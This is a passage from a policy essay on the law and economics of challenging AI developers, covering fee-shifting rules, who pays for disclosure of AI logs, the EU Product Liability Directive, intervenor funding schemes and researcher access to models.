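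### Laboratory studies and one-way fee shifting

Researchers can hold the facts of a dispute fixed in a laboratory. Katz describes a 1988 experiment in which Don Coursey and L. R. Stanley asked pairs of students at the University of Wyoming to divide tokens worth real money. If a pair did not agree in time, a random draw divided the tokens and the pair paid a fine of 40% of the tokens' value. Some pairs split the fine equally, as under the American rule. In others, the student who received fewer tokens paid all of it, as under the English rule. Pairs settled more often under the English rule.

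That result probably reflects caution, because everyone knew the odds of the draw and so nobody could be overconfident or hold secret information. Those are the main reasons to expect fewer settlements under the English rule. Unlike these students, an AI developer may know far more about its system than the challenger does.

Thomas Rowe and others gave lawyers and law students imaginary injury and civil rights cases to negotiate. The participants had no money at stake, and the results were mixed. Katz interprets them as showing that fee shifting had its strongest effect when it favoured only one side and that side was cautious or short of money. One-way fee shifting might therefore strengthen a poor challenger's bargaining position against a developer.

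Evidence from real cases supports the same conclusion. A 1976 US law introduced one-way fee shifting for people who sued over violations of their constitutional rights. Katz reports that Stewart Schwab and Theodore Eisenberg found little sign that the number of lawsuits rose afterwards, but some evidence that more cases went to trial and that plaintiffs won fewer of them. This suggests that plaintiffs mainly used the law to demand better settlements. The evidence is tentative because the effects were small and some courts had already been awarding fees before 1976.

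### Evidence that helps people outside the case

A suit can be worthwhile for a challenger but wasteful for society, or the reverse. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, points out that a claimant deciding whether to sue counts only its own legal costs, not the defendant's, so there could be too many lawsuits. The private and social benefits also differ, because the claimant wants damages, which only move money between the parties, while society gains if the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful.

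Under the American rule, the businesses with the doubtful $150 million claim would sue because they would gain $5 million on average. If the developer had already withdrawn the system and the case would not change anyone else's behaviour, the two sides would spend $100 million mainly to decide who should bear a past loss.

Now suppose that the claim is for only $45 million, still with a 30% chance of winning, but that winning would expose a fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion of harm to other people. The suit would prevent $300 million of harm on average, three times what both sides would spend. Yet the businesses wouldn't sue under any of the three rules, because the suit would be worth −$26.5 million to them under the American rule, −$56.5 million under the English rule and −$14.5 million with one-way fee shifting.

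Fee rules can't close this gap because they only move legal costs between the two parties. The English rule makes a challenger consider the developer's costs, but a winning challenger gets nothing for the harm its evidence prevents elsewhere. If a losing challenger paid for a thorough study that shows a system to be safe, customers and regulators benefit, but under the English rule the challenger would have to bear both the cost of the study and the developer's legal costs.

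In the running example, nine studies in ten would find the system safe. Under the American rule, a challenger paying $120 million for a study would need more than $1.2 billion at stake to make the study worthwhile. The English rule would raise that threshold to $1.26 billion if the developer spent $20 million on its own study. One-way fee shifting would reduce the threshold from $1.2 billion only to $1.08 billion, because the challenger would probably lose and recover nothing. The challenger would also still have to raise the $120 million up front.

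Courts could instead award more than the claimant lost, as US antitrust law does by tripling damages. Tripling the $45 million claim to $135 million would make it worth $500,000 under the American rule, just enough for the businesses to sue. Katz reports Kaplow's finding that multiplied damages are a cheaper deterrent than fee shifting, because they encourage suits by the people who can bring them at the lowest cost. Courts could also set the challenger's reward separately from the developer's penalty, so that the reward can be large enough to attract challengers without making the penalty too large or too small. But if the reward depends on winning, a challenger whose careful tests show that a system is safe must pay for them itself.

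## Who pays for evidence that only the developer holds

A challenger that can afford to sue may still lose because the developer holds most of the evidence. Suppose a family believes a chatbot's advice led to a serious injury. The family may have saved part of the conversation, but the developer has the complete logs, its safety test results, its training records and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. After a car accident, the family could hire an engineer to examine the wreck. It can't do that with a model that runs on the developer's computers, especially if the developer has since replaced it with a newer version.

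Courts can order one side to hand over evidence to the other, a process called disclosure (or discovery in the United States). Someone then has to find the right records, remove other people's personal details and check for confidential legal advice. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes two rulings on such requests in copyright suits against OpenAI. In the first, the court refused to make the New York Times hand over logs of its own use of AI. It found the logs irrelevant to the main issue and the cost disproportionate in any case, estimating that checking more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal material would cost more than $1 million, or about $12.50 an entry. In December 2025 it ordered OpenAI to produce millions of anonymised ChatGPT logs, which it found relevant and worth the burden.

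Even then, the logs may not settle the matter. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through imagined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, and assumes that the developer willingly hands over its documentation, training data and logs. An expert would still struggle to prove what went wrong, because these systems learn statistical patterns instead of causes, are hard to inspect, and can react unpredictably to new situations. Some also keep learning after release, so their behaviour may have changed since the accident. The family therefore has to pay for expert analysis as well as for access.

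### When the holder pays

Suppose the family is claiming $8 million. It has a 10% chance of winning without the logs and a 40% chance with them. Extracting and searching the logs would cost $1 million, and reviewing them another $2 million. The logs add 30% × $8 million, or $2.4 million, to the expected value of the claim.

If the developer has to pay the $3 million, the family will ask for the logs, since asking costs it almost nothing. *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (Cooter and Rubinfeld, 1994) calls a request a misuse if it costs the two sides more than it adds to the value of the requester's claim. The family's request fits this definition because it costs $600,000 more than it adds. When the holder of the evidence pays, requesters have no reason to avoid such requests.

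A claimant can also extract money by threatening to make a request. In Cooter and Rubinfeld's model, the two sides split the savings from settling equally, so each dollar of cost a claimant can credibly threaten to impose raises the settlement by 50 cents. A threat to demand the logs could be worth $1.5 million to a claimant who had no interest in reading them. *One-Way Fee Shifting After Summary Judgment* (2018) argues that defendants therefore pay too much to settle. *Discovery cost shifting has its time come* objects that the rule gives nobody a reason to compare the value of the information with the cost of producing it.

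But Cooter and Rubinfeld's definition of misuse leaves out the benefit to people outside the case. Even a 1% chance that the logs would prevent $100 million of harm to other users would add $1 million to their value. That would bring the total to $3.4 million, enough to justify the cost of the request. So a rule that blocked everything they define as misuse would block some requests that benefit the public.

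### When the requester pays

If the family has to pay, it won't ask for the logs, because they would cost $3 million and add only $2.4 million to its claim. It also can't use that cost to threaten the developer, since it would be the one paying.

The developer now has a reason to make disclosure expensive. It could hire costlier lawyers or have them read every page instead of searching for key words. If a careful search would cost $1 million in total, the family would gain $1.4 million on average by paying for it. If the developer chooses a $3 million method instead, the family would lose money on average by making the request. Cooter and Rubinfeld expect courts to limit this by charging the requester only reasonable costs. That will be difficult with AI, because few judges know what it should cost to search a developer's systems.

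They also think that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can largely solve the problem of poor claimants. That seems too optimistic in this case. A law firm that advanced the $3 million would get it back only if the family won, so it would lose $1.8 million of it on average. A one-third share of the damages would bring in only about $1.1 million on average, so the firm would probably turn the case down.

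A developer whose logs show it was not at fault has some reason to produce them without being ordered to. If the chatbot repeatedly told the user to see a doctor, showing this to the family might persuade them to drop the case. The family might therefore take a developer's silence as a sign of guilt, as with the videotape in Hay and Spier's accident example. But the more expensive disclosure is, the less anyone can infer from silence. Playing a tape costs almost nothing, whereas a developer can stay silent about its logs simply to save $3 million.

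Cooter and Rubinfeld propose a compromise in which the holder pays up to a fixed threshold and the requester pays any reasonable cost beyond it. They set the threshold so that both sides spend the same. If answering the plaintiff's requests costs the defendant $2,000, and answering the defendant's requests costs the plaintiff $1,000, the threshold is $1,500. The defendant pays $1,500 of its own costs, and the plaintiff pays the remaining $500 plus its own $1,000. Courts would have to base the threshold on similar past cases, because either side could otherwise influence it through its own requests.

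For the family, whose own records cost almost nothing to produce, the threshold would be about $1.5 million. The developer could pay that easily, but the family probably couldn't. Cooter and Rubinfeld assume that the two sides have equal bargaining power, and accept that the rule would need changing if they didn't. A court could set the threshold much higher in suits by individuals, so that the claimant still paid, but only for unusually broad requests. The court would have few past AI cases to help it choose the figure.

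### How US courts divide the bill

US federal courts presume that the holder of evidence pays to produce it, but can make the requester pay some or all of the cost if the burden on the holder is undue. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Judge Scheindlin (2003) set out an influential way to decide who pays. Laura Zubulake, who had earned about $650,000 a year at the bank UBS, was suing it for sex discrimination. She wanted emails that survived only on backup tapes, and each tape took about five days to restore.

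Scheindlin held that a court should normally consider moving the cost only when data are hard to access, as they were on these tapes. She warned that moving it too often "may effectively end discovery" when individuals sue large companies. To get some facts before deciding, she ordered UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice at its own expense. She then weighed seven factors, roughly in this order of importance:

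1. how closely the request targets relevant information;
2. whether the information is available elsewhere;
3. the cost compared with the amount in dispute;
4. the cost compared with each side's resources;
5. which side can control the cost, and has a reason to;
6. the importance of the issues in the case;
7. how much each side would benefit from the information.

The five tapes yielded about 600 relevant emails, many of which UBS hadn't produced before. Zubulake considered 68 of them highly relevant, though none directly showed discrimination. Restoring and searching the remaining tapes would cost about $166,000, and reviewing the results another $108,000. In her second ruling, Scheindlin made Zubulake pay a quarter of the restoration and search costs and UBS pay the rest, including the full cost of review. Zubulake's share was about $41,000, or 15% of the total.

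UBS had to pay the whole cost of the review because it alone controlled that cost. It had chosen a senior associate at a leading law firm, at $410 an hour, for work that a cheaper lawyer could have done. Making the holder of the evidence pay for its review removes much of the worry about inflated bills, since a holder that overspends wastes its own money.

If the family's logs were on the developer's active systems, the developer would normally pay the full $3 million. If they were in an archive that was hard to search, the family would pay a quarter of the $1 million extraction cost under the same split, or $250,000. But the cost is a much larger fraction of the amount in dispute than in Zubulake's case, so a judge might give the family a larger share of the bill or refuse the request as disproportionate.

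### The EU's new rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

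The previous directive, from 1985, applied to movable goods, which lawyers interpreted as tangible ones (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*). The new directive expressly includes software and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It also covers an older system once a software update or continued learning has substantially changed it. Only individuals can claim compensation, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data, so the businesses in the previous example couldn't use it to recover their losses.

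The family would have to prove that the product was defective, that someone suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps with the evidence in several steps:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. Saved messages and medical records might be enough.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
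3. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the developer complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the family shows they are likely.
5. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Disclosure can require the developer to compile new documents from its existing records. A court can also require the developer to present complicated evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. To protect trade secrets, the court can limit who may read a document or attend a hearing, or release only an edited version. The directive doesn't specify who pays for these measures, so that depends on each country's rules.

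The fourth step matters most for AI. The European Union lists machine learning, and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings, among the things that can make a case too difficult. The family has to argue that it faces such difficulties, but doesn't have to prove them or explain how the system works. The family must then persuade the court only that a defect or causal link is likely, which is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

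A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury. This presumption of causation will help claimants less with new kinds of AI harm, because courts will have few similar cases to compare.

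Developers keep some strong defences. They can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. AI developers may use it often, since safety testing is immature. EU law also doesn't count information as a product, so a developer might argue that bad advice from a chatbot is no different from bad advice in an e-book. The family would reply that the software itself was unsafe because it produced harmful advice for that user. Courts will have to settle this dispute before many cases like this one can succeed.

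### The directive that the EU dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions the court would also have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output.

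This would have helped people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. For example, a business could have claimed for its losses, and a patient could have sued a hospital that had used a sound AI system carelessly. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the EU's lawmakers. It withdrew the proposal later that year. Some critics had also argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product rules. Fault claims now depend on national laws, which differ in how much evidence they make defendants disclose.

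### The family's case under each rule

Assume that the family would spend another $1 million on its case, and that each side pays its own legal fees. If the developer refuses to disclose the logs under the EU rules, the family might have a 70% chance of winning, because it would still have to show that the defect caused the injury. The table shows who would pay for the logs, and what the suit would be worth to the family on average:

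| Rule | Developer pays | Family pays | Value of the suit to the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder pays | $3 million | Nothing | $2.2 million |
| Requester pays | Nothing | $3 million | −$0.8 million |
| Cooter and Rubinfeld's two-part rule | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Zubulake split for archived logs | $2.75 million | $0.25 million | $1.95 million |
| EU, developer discloses at its own expense | $3 million | Nothing | $2.2 million |
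| EU, developer refuses | Nothing | Nothing | $4.6 million |
| No disclosure and no presumption | Nothing | Nothing | −$0.2 million |

If nobody pays and the court presumes nothing, the family gives up. The developer saves $3 million and probably avoids a trial, even if the logs would have shown that its model was dangerous.

The EU presumption protects the family from this, but it may not get the logs disclosed. Suppose the developer doesn't know what they contain. It expects to pay $6.2 million if it discloses them ($3 million for the work and $3.2 million in damages), but only $5.6 million in damages if it refuses. Refusing is cheaper and also keeps the logs from other claimants and the press. If the developer knew the logs would clear it, it would disclose them, since the $3 million for the work is less than $5.6 million in damages. The presumption therefore works well for compensating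 claimants but less well for finding faults. Countries that want the evidence will need further penalties for refusing, which the directive leaves to national law.

The court might also decide that spending $3 million on an $8 million claim is disproportionate. The developer could then decline the request without triggering the presumption. The family could still argue that the case was too complex to prove in the ordinary way, but it would have to use the little evidence it had to show that a defect was likely.

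### Fishing, leaks and missing records

Developers worry that claimants will demand huge numbers of records in the hope of finding something embarrassing. The EU's plausibility requirement stops some of these requests, and courts are supposed to reject searches that aren't specific. Sampling can narrow the others. A judge could order the developer to review a twentieth of the family's logs, for about $150,000, and decide about the rest after seeing the results. This works best when similar records appear throughout the logs. If one conversation decides the case, the judge should order that conversation first.

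Another objection is that disclosure could spread dangerous information, but a recent ruling suggests that courts can limit this risk without keeping everything secret. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and survivors and the provincial government later sued OpenAI for negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to keep all the shooter's chat logs sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused because OpenAI hadn't shown specific and compelling reasons. She ordered the release of most of the logs but held back conversations about weapons and explosives while the two sides worked out a narrow proposal for sealing them.

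The ruling was about what the public may read, and didn't decide who should pay to produce the logs. But it required the developer to justify secrecy, which matters for people outside the case who might learn from the evidence.

Weights need stronger protection than chat logs, but the family would rarely need a copy. An expert could work at the developer's offices, give the old version of the model the same prompts many times and record how often it produced the harmful advice. Unlike the logs, this would show whether the advice was a rare accident or a common fault.

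Such a test is possible only if the developer has kept the old version. A developer may prefer to delete records, or avoid making them, if they could cause it to lose a lawsuit. In Zubulake's case, UBS told staff to save relevant documents, but her supervisor apparently deleted some of his emails, which survived only on the tapes. Under the EU's rules, a product is presumed defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires, which discourages missing logs but does less about records that no law requires.

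A duty to keep everything would be expensive and would expose more private data to theft, because developers would have to store every conversation for as long as injured people could bring claims. In the EU, that is generally up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Lawmakers could instead require developers to keep old model versions and test results for the full period, and to preserve a user's conversations once someone reports an injury. They could also make developers pay any extra cost caused by storing records in a form that is hard to search, so that developers can't shift that cost to claimants.

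Courts would cut much of the cost by letting claimants share evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The eight states used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, but sued separately. If 13 such cases needed the same internal test records, and these cost $3 million to produce, producing them once would cost about $230,000 per case. Judges would have to write confidentiality orders that let claimants use records produced in other cases.

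## Funding challengers who have little money

Sharing evidence lowers the cost of each lawsuit, but somebody still has to pay for the first one. In the running example, it takes about 12,000 people, each with $100,000 at stake, to justify a challenger's $120 million study. Anyone who refuses to pay their $10,000 share gets the same protection if the others fund the study, and if enough people refuse for this reason, the study won't be funded.

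*Helping "Concerned Volunteers Working out of Their Kitchens"* (Valiante and Bogart, 1993) describes the same free-rider problem in government hearings on energy prices and the environment. According to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), one group's work in a Californian hearing saved a utility's customers an estimated $354 million, and the group was paid $784,000 for it. If five million customers had shared the saving equally, each would have gained about $71, so none of them would have spent $784,000 to get it.

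A challenger may need money for lawyers, money for experts, protection from the other side's legal costs, and access to the AI system and its records. Most tools meet only some of these needs:

| Tool | Lawyers | Experts | Protection from the other side's costs | Technical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US one-way fee shifting | After a win | After a win, under some laws | Yes, unless the case was frivolous | No |
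| English rule for injury claims | After a win | After a win | Mostly | No |
| English caps in environmental cases | After a win, within a £35,000 total | Within the same total | Above £5,000 or £10,000 | No |
| Payment for taking part in hearings | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed | No |
| Class actions and litigation funding | If the claim is large | If the claim is large | Sometimes | No |
| Researcher access and safe harbours | No | No | No | Yes |

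### One-way fee shifting in practice

US civil rights law uses one-way fee shifting, except that a losing claimant may have to pay the defendant's fees if the suit was frivolous or had no foundation. The Clean Air Act and several other environmental laws let courts award fees to people who sue polluters or the government, and these awards can include the cost of expert witnesses.

Other laws don't cover experts' fees. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor gave the parents' right to recover lawyers' fees as one reason they could fairly bear the burden of persuasion. Seven months later, the Supreme Court held in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006) that the same law didn't cover experts' fees. The Murphys had won their case and wanted $29,350 for an educational consultant. In an AI case the experts could easily cost more than the lawyers, so under a similar law a challenger who won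 could still have to pay much of the bill.

The Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980 covers many suits against the US government. Individuals worth up to $2 million can recover their legal fees if they win, as can businesses worth up to $7 million with no more than 500 employees. But the government pays nothing if its position was "substantially justified", meaning that a reasonable person could have thought it correct. An AI regulator could often meet that test, even after losing, if experts had disagreed about the system it approved.

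Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, claimants also generally can't recover their legal fees if the defendant gives in before the court decides anything, although some environmental laws are worded broadly enough to allow it. An AI developer could therefore fight a case for two years, withdraw the system the day before judgment and leave the challenger to pay its own lawyers.

### England's limits on what a loser pays

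England normally makes the loser of a lawsuit pay the winner's legal costs, but since April 2013 people who lose a personal injury claim have generally owed the defendant nothing unless the claim was dishonest or had no reasonable basis. In return, the government stopped making losing defendants pay the success fees of "no win, no fee" lawyers. Injured people now pay those fees out of their damages, up to a quarter of the compensation for the injury itself and for past losses. This protection from costs would help a family injured by a chatbot's advice, but not a business that lost money.

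Environmental challenges to decisions by public bodies have had caps on costs since the same month, because an international treaty called the Aarhus Convention requires that they not be "prohibitively expensive". Under Ministry of Justice rules, a losing claimant pays at most £5,000 as an individual or £10,000 as an organisation or business, and a losing defendant pays at most £35,000. Claimants must disclose their finances, and a judge can change a cap as long as the case doesn't become prohibitively expensive for the claimant.

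The caps reduce the financial risk of suing, but challengers still need money for their own lawyers. An environmental group that spends £100,000 on its lawyers is £110,000 poorer if it loses and at least £65,000 poorer if it wins. It also has to show that its case falls under the treaty. Solicitors Journal's *Peart v Defra* (2026) describes a 2026 High Court ruling that applied the caps to a sheep farmer's dispute over farm subsidies. FTB Chambers' *Aarhus Costs Protection in Agricultural Subsidy Judicial Reviews* (2026) reports that the farmer had argued that the subsidy scheme had environmental purposes. A challenge to planning permission for a data centre might qualify, but a challenge to the approval of an AI model probably wouldn't, so lawmakers would have to write a separate cap for it.

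### Paying people to take part in hearings

A regulator that holds hearings can pay outsiders, called intervenors, to take part. Thirteen US states now pay intervenors to appear in utility hearings, according to *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026). The Environmental Defense Fund, which co-published that study, takes part in such hearings itself.

California has compensated intervenors in utility hearings since 1981. After a hearing, an intervenor can claim its costs if it made a "substantial contribution" and paying for it was a significant hardship. A group can meet the hardship test by showing that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part. The group needn't be poor, which makes sense because people who could afford to contribute also free-ride. The utility pays the claim and recovers the money from its customers.

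From 2008 to 2012 the state's utilities commission awarded $25.5 million for 337 claims. Half went to The Utility Reform Network (TURN). Sforza's *Ratepayers Spend Millions to Save Billions on Utilities* reports that TURN received another $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024. TURN has 12 lawyers and five analysts, and works on about 100 cases a year. It helped stop one utility from charging customers $514 million for wildfire prevention before the commission had reviewed the spending, and helped cut utilities' permitted profits by $400 million.

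In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission paid The Utility Reform Network (TURN) its full claim of $289,380 for work on a case about connecting customers to the grid. *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) records that the commission had refused the spending increases requested by the utility PG&E and approved smaller ones. This doesn't prove that TURN caused the savings, since the commission also has its own staff who argue for customers. But the sums at stake are so large that the payments would be worthwhile even if TURN deserved only 5% of the credit.

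An intervenor can be paid without winning the argument. The California State Auditor describes a case in which the commission rejected a group's position but paid the group anyway, because it had offered a useful point of view. The same rule would suit AI hearings, where a careful objection can improve a decision without reversing it.

Ontario instead required funding for intervenors before the hearing. Under a 1988 law that took effect in April 1989, the company or public body that wanted permission for a project had to fund its critics. A panel chose which groups received money. Each group had to represent a distinct public interest, lack the money to do so properly, have a record of concern about the issue, try to join forces with similar groups, and present a clear plan for spending the money. The funding covered lawyers only at legal aid rates, and the hearing board could inspect a group's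 accounts and demand repayment.

In three years, 71 applicants received C$25 million for 22 hearings. Of that, C$23 million went on a single hearing about the long-term plans of the electricity company Ontario Hydro. In the other hearings, the average award was about C$50,000. Ontario Hydro changed its plan significantly and then withdrew it in January 1993, after presenting evidence for nearly two years. Demand for electricity had weakened by then, so the funded groups don't deserve all the credit.

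Valiante and Bogart reviewed the scheme for the province and concluded that it had raised the number and quality of interventions. The scheme still ended in April 1996. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Environmental rights now* blames a new government intent on cutting spending, although developers and utilities had paid for the awards.

The Ontario Energy Board, the province's energy regulator, still reimburses intervenors after hearings. In one case about Toronto's electricity prices, it awarded C$837,000, about a third of it to associations of building owners and large power users. Valiante and Bogart had warned that schemes that base awards on groups' contributions rather than their need also pay groups that could have afforded to take part anyway.

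A narrow definition of who counts as affected can deny funding to people with good reason to bring a challenge. Alberta's energy regulator paid only people with an interest in the affected land, which shut out most environmental groups. An AI scheme open only to a developer's customers would likewise exclude patients whose hospital a criminal attacked using the developer's system.

### When the money arrives

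Paying challengers after they have done the work lets a regulator judge it first, but the challengers have to find the money in the meantime. The California Public Utilities Commission has 75 days to decide a claim, and it met that deadline for only 6% of claims between 2008 and 2012. Its *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) shows that claims from October 2024 were still pending in August 2026. One organisation told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits about 30 months on average from the start of a case until payment. While they wait, some groups borrow at 9% to 10% a year. At 10%, borrowing $300,000 for 30 months costs about $75,000 in interest.

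Michigan pays up to 85% of a grant as costs arise, and the rest after an independent board approves a final report. In 2024 the state gave $2.1 million to five organisations. The board credits them with very large savings, including $124 million in one case. But it lists that full amount under two groups, so its totals are a poor guide to what each grant achieved.

Early payment also protects a challenger whose opponent gives up. In 2011 the phone company AT&T abandoned its takeover of T-Mobile before California's commission had ruled on it. The commission paid the intervenors anyway, and AT&T sued. A state appeals court held that the intervenors could still be paid, but only for contributing to specific orders the commission had issued during the case. Under that rule, a critic whose findings persuaded an AI developer to drop a dangerous system could recover very little.

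### Claims big enough to attract investors

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, which solves the free-rider problem because the costs come out of the shared winnings. Suppose a faulty AI system costs 100,000 customers $5,000 each, or $500 million in total, and the lawsuit would cost $40 million. No customer would spend that much to recover $5,000. But a law firm with a 30% chance of winning and a 30% share of the damages would expect to earn $45 million, slightly more than the lawsuit would cost.

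Litigation funding is similar in that an investor pays the costs in return for part of the winnings. It would do little for the businesses in the earlier example of the English and American fee rules. Under the American rule, an investor would need at least 89% of any damages from their $150 million claim to cover the $40 million cost on average. On the strong $45 million claim, the investor would lose money on average even if it took all the damages.

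Both methods leave out many of the harms that matter most in AI safety. A group that wants to stop a dangerous release before anyone gets hurt has no damages to share. Courts may refuse to combine injury claims if each person used a chatbot differently. US companies can also block class actions by writing contracts that make customers bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator. An investor that wants its money back has little reason to refuse a settlement that keeps the evidence secret.

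### Getting access to the system

Funding experts is of little use if they can't examine anything. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator must approve each request. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

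The EU's Digital Services Act has a good approval process to copy for AI, because a regulator, not the company, decides which researchers get access to the company's data. But the law covers an AI service only if the European Commission classes it as a very large platform or search engine. It also gives researchers no money to analyse the data.

Some AI developers give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 of credits through its Researcher Access Program. A run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs $1.84 on average, so $1,000 buys about 540 runs. With that many, a researcher would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 180 runs, but only about a 5% chance of seeing one that happens once in 10,000.

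Developers can also suspend researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them for testing a model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers' terms of use often forbid the methods researchers need, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend the accounts of those doing it (a technical one). An outside body such as a university could decide who qualifies, so that developers couldn't protect only researchers they favour.

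Companies have adopted parts of this idea. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards of up to $25,000 for finding ways around certain safeguards, though they decide who may take part and what to test. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. A reward or a promise not to sue helps only with the tests it covers, and the developer can still refuse deeper access.

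In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend a copyright exemption for research into harmful AI outputs, mainly because the obstacles came from companies' control of accounts and not from copyright law. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI went further, although signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against them for responsible testing.

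### Weak cases, regular objectors and delay

Paying challengers could encourage weak cases, but regulators can refuse to fund those cases. California's commission reduced 80% of claims between 2008 and 2012, for reasons such as excessive hours or too little contribution, and the cuts came to 16% of the money intervenors requested. Ontario's panel rejected weak plans before anyone spent the money. Valiante and Bogart found that the evidence didn't support complaints that the scheme encouraged unfocused interventions, discouraged worthwhile projects or made hearings much longer.

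Conditions for funding challengers can be too strict. Colorado has had a law on paying intervenors since 1996, but its requirements are so demanding that nobody has ever received payment. Maine used to pay only at the end of a case, and nobody applied.

Critics are right that a few organisations collect most of the money. Consumer Watchdog received 97% of the fees in California's separate scheme for insurance hearings in 2025 (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Its fees had more than doubled in a year, to $1.4 million (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). Slow payment explains some of this concentration, because newcomers can't wait years for their money. But Michigan pays promptly and still funded only five groups in 2024, so expertise probably matters too. Companies send experienced specialists to these hearings, which would put a challenger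 who appears once at a disadvantage.

A group that depends on these payments may look for cases to object to. An AI fund could limit this risk by paying only for issues that the regulator considers important and by reserving part of its budget for new applicants.

Delay is the most serious objection. California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, has called for changes to that state's scheme, partly because of delays (The Answer San Diego, *Rewarding delay*, 2026). In Britain, a legal challenge to a major road scheme costs taxpayers an average of £60 million to £120 million, mostly because workers stand idle while materials get more expensive (Dumitriu, *The real problem with JR*, 2026). A £10,000 cap on the challenger's liability is a tiny fraction of that cost.

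Yet the caps haven't led to a large increase in cases. Environmental challenges in England fell from a peak of 180 a year to about 84, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Prohibitive legal costs and government reforms could be behind fall*. The Environmental Law Foundation, which obtained the figures, suspects that many people still can't afford to sue.

Britain is trying two ways to reduce delay. One, in force since February 2026, lets a judge who finds a challenge to a major infrastructure project totally without merit prevent an appeal. A judge soon used this power against a parish council's challenge to a solar farm in Kent, and Dumitriu expects the farm to open a year earlier as a result. The power removes hopeless cases without making good ones more expensive to bring.

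EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026) reports that the government also plans to change the environmental caps by the end of 2027. In *Aarhus Convention*, Sackman (2026), the minister responsible, explains that the aim is to favour genuine challenges over a small number without merit. Burges Salmon's *The reform of the planning judicial review system* (2026) lists the proposals, which include raising the caps with inflation and doubling them at each stage of a case. If a group raised money from the public, its cap would be 70% of the amount raised. A group that collected £100,000 might owe £70,000 and so could safely spend only £30,000 on its own lawyers, which would weaken good cases as much as bad ones.

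### Criticising a study instead of repeating it

The challenger in the running example could avoid most of its $120 million bill by writing a risk case, the kind of attack on a developer's safety argument that Buhl and colleagues mention. The law would have to require the developer to publish its $20 million study, including the test plan, every result and the full argument. Suppose a few specialists could then rerun the most doubtful tests and write the risk case in several months for $1 million. They might need to see some dangerous details in a secure room, but they wouldn't have to rebuild the evidence.

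Suppose also that the developer's study misses one in five unsafe systems, so about 2% of the systems that pass are unsafe. Releasing one does $8 billion of damage after subtracting the developer's profit. If the critic catches a quarter of these unsafe systems, the $1 million review is worth about 2% × 25% × $8 billion, or $40 million.

Someone who would lose $100,000 if the system were unsafe gains only about $500 on average from the review, so 2,000 such people would have to share its cost. That is easier than finding 12,000 people to pay $10,000 each, but each would still be tempted to let the others pay. A levy on developers could fund the reviews instead. Reviewing ten studies a year would cost $10 million, which is 5% on top of the $200 million that developers spent on the studies. A panel independent of the developers could choose the critics in advance, as in Ontario, and pay them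 as they work, as in Michigan. The critics should receive the same fee whether or not they find a fault.

The speed of the review matters more than the critic's fee. If the system earns its $2 billion over two years, each week of delay costs the developer about $19 million, so a delay of just over two weeks would cancel the benefit of the review. The critic should therefore start as soon as the developer submits its study and finish while the regulator is still reading it. Each percentage point that false alarms add to the chance of blocking a safe system also costs $18 million. A critic who reports a dangerous failure should therefore have to give the regulator the exact prompts and settings, so it can rerun the test before acting.

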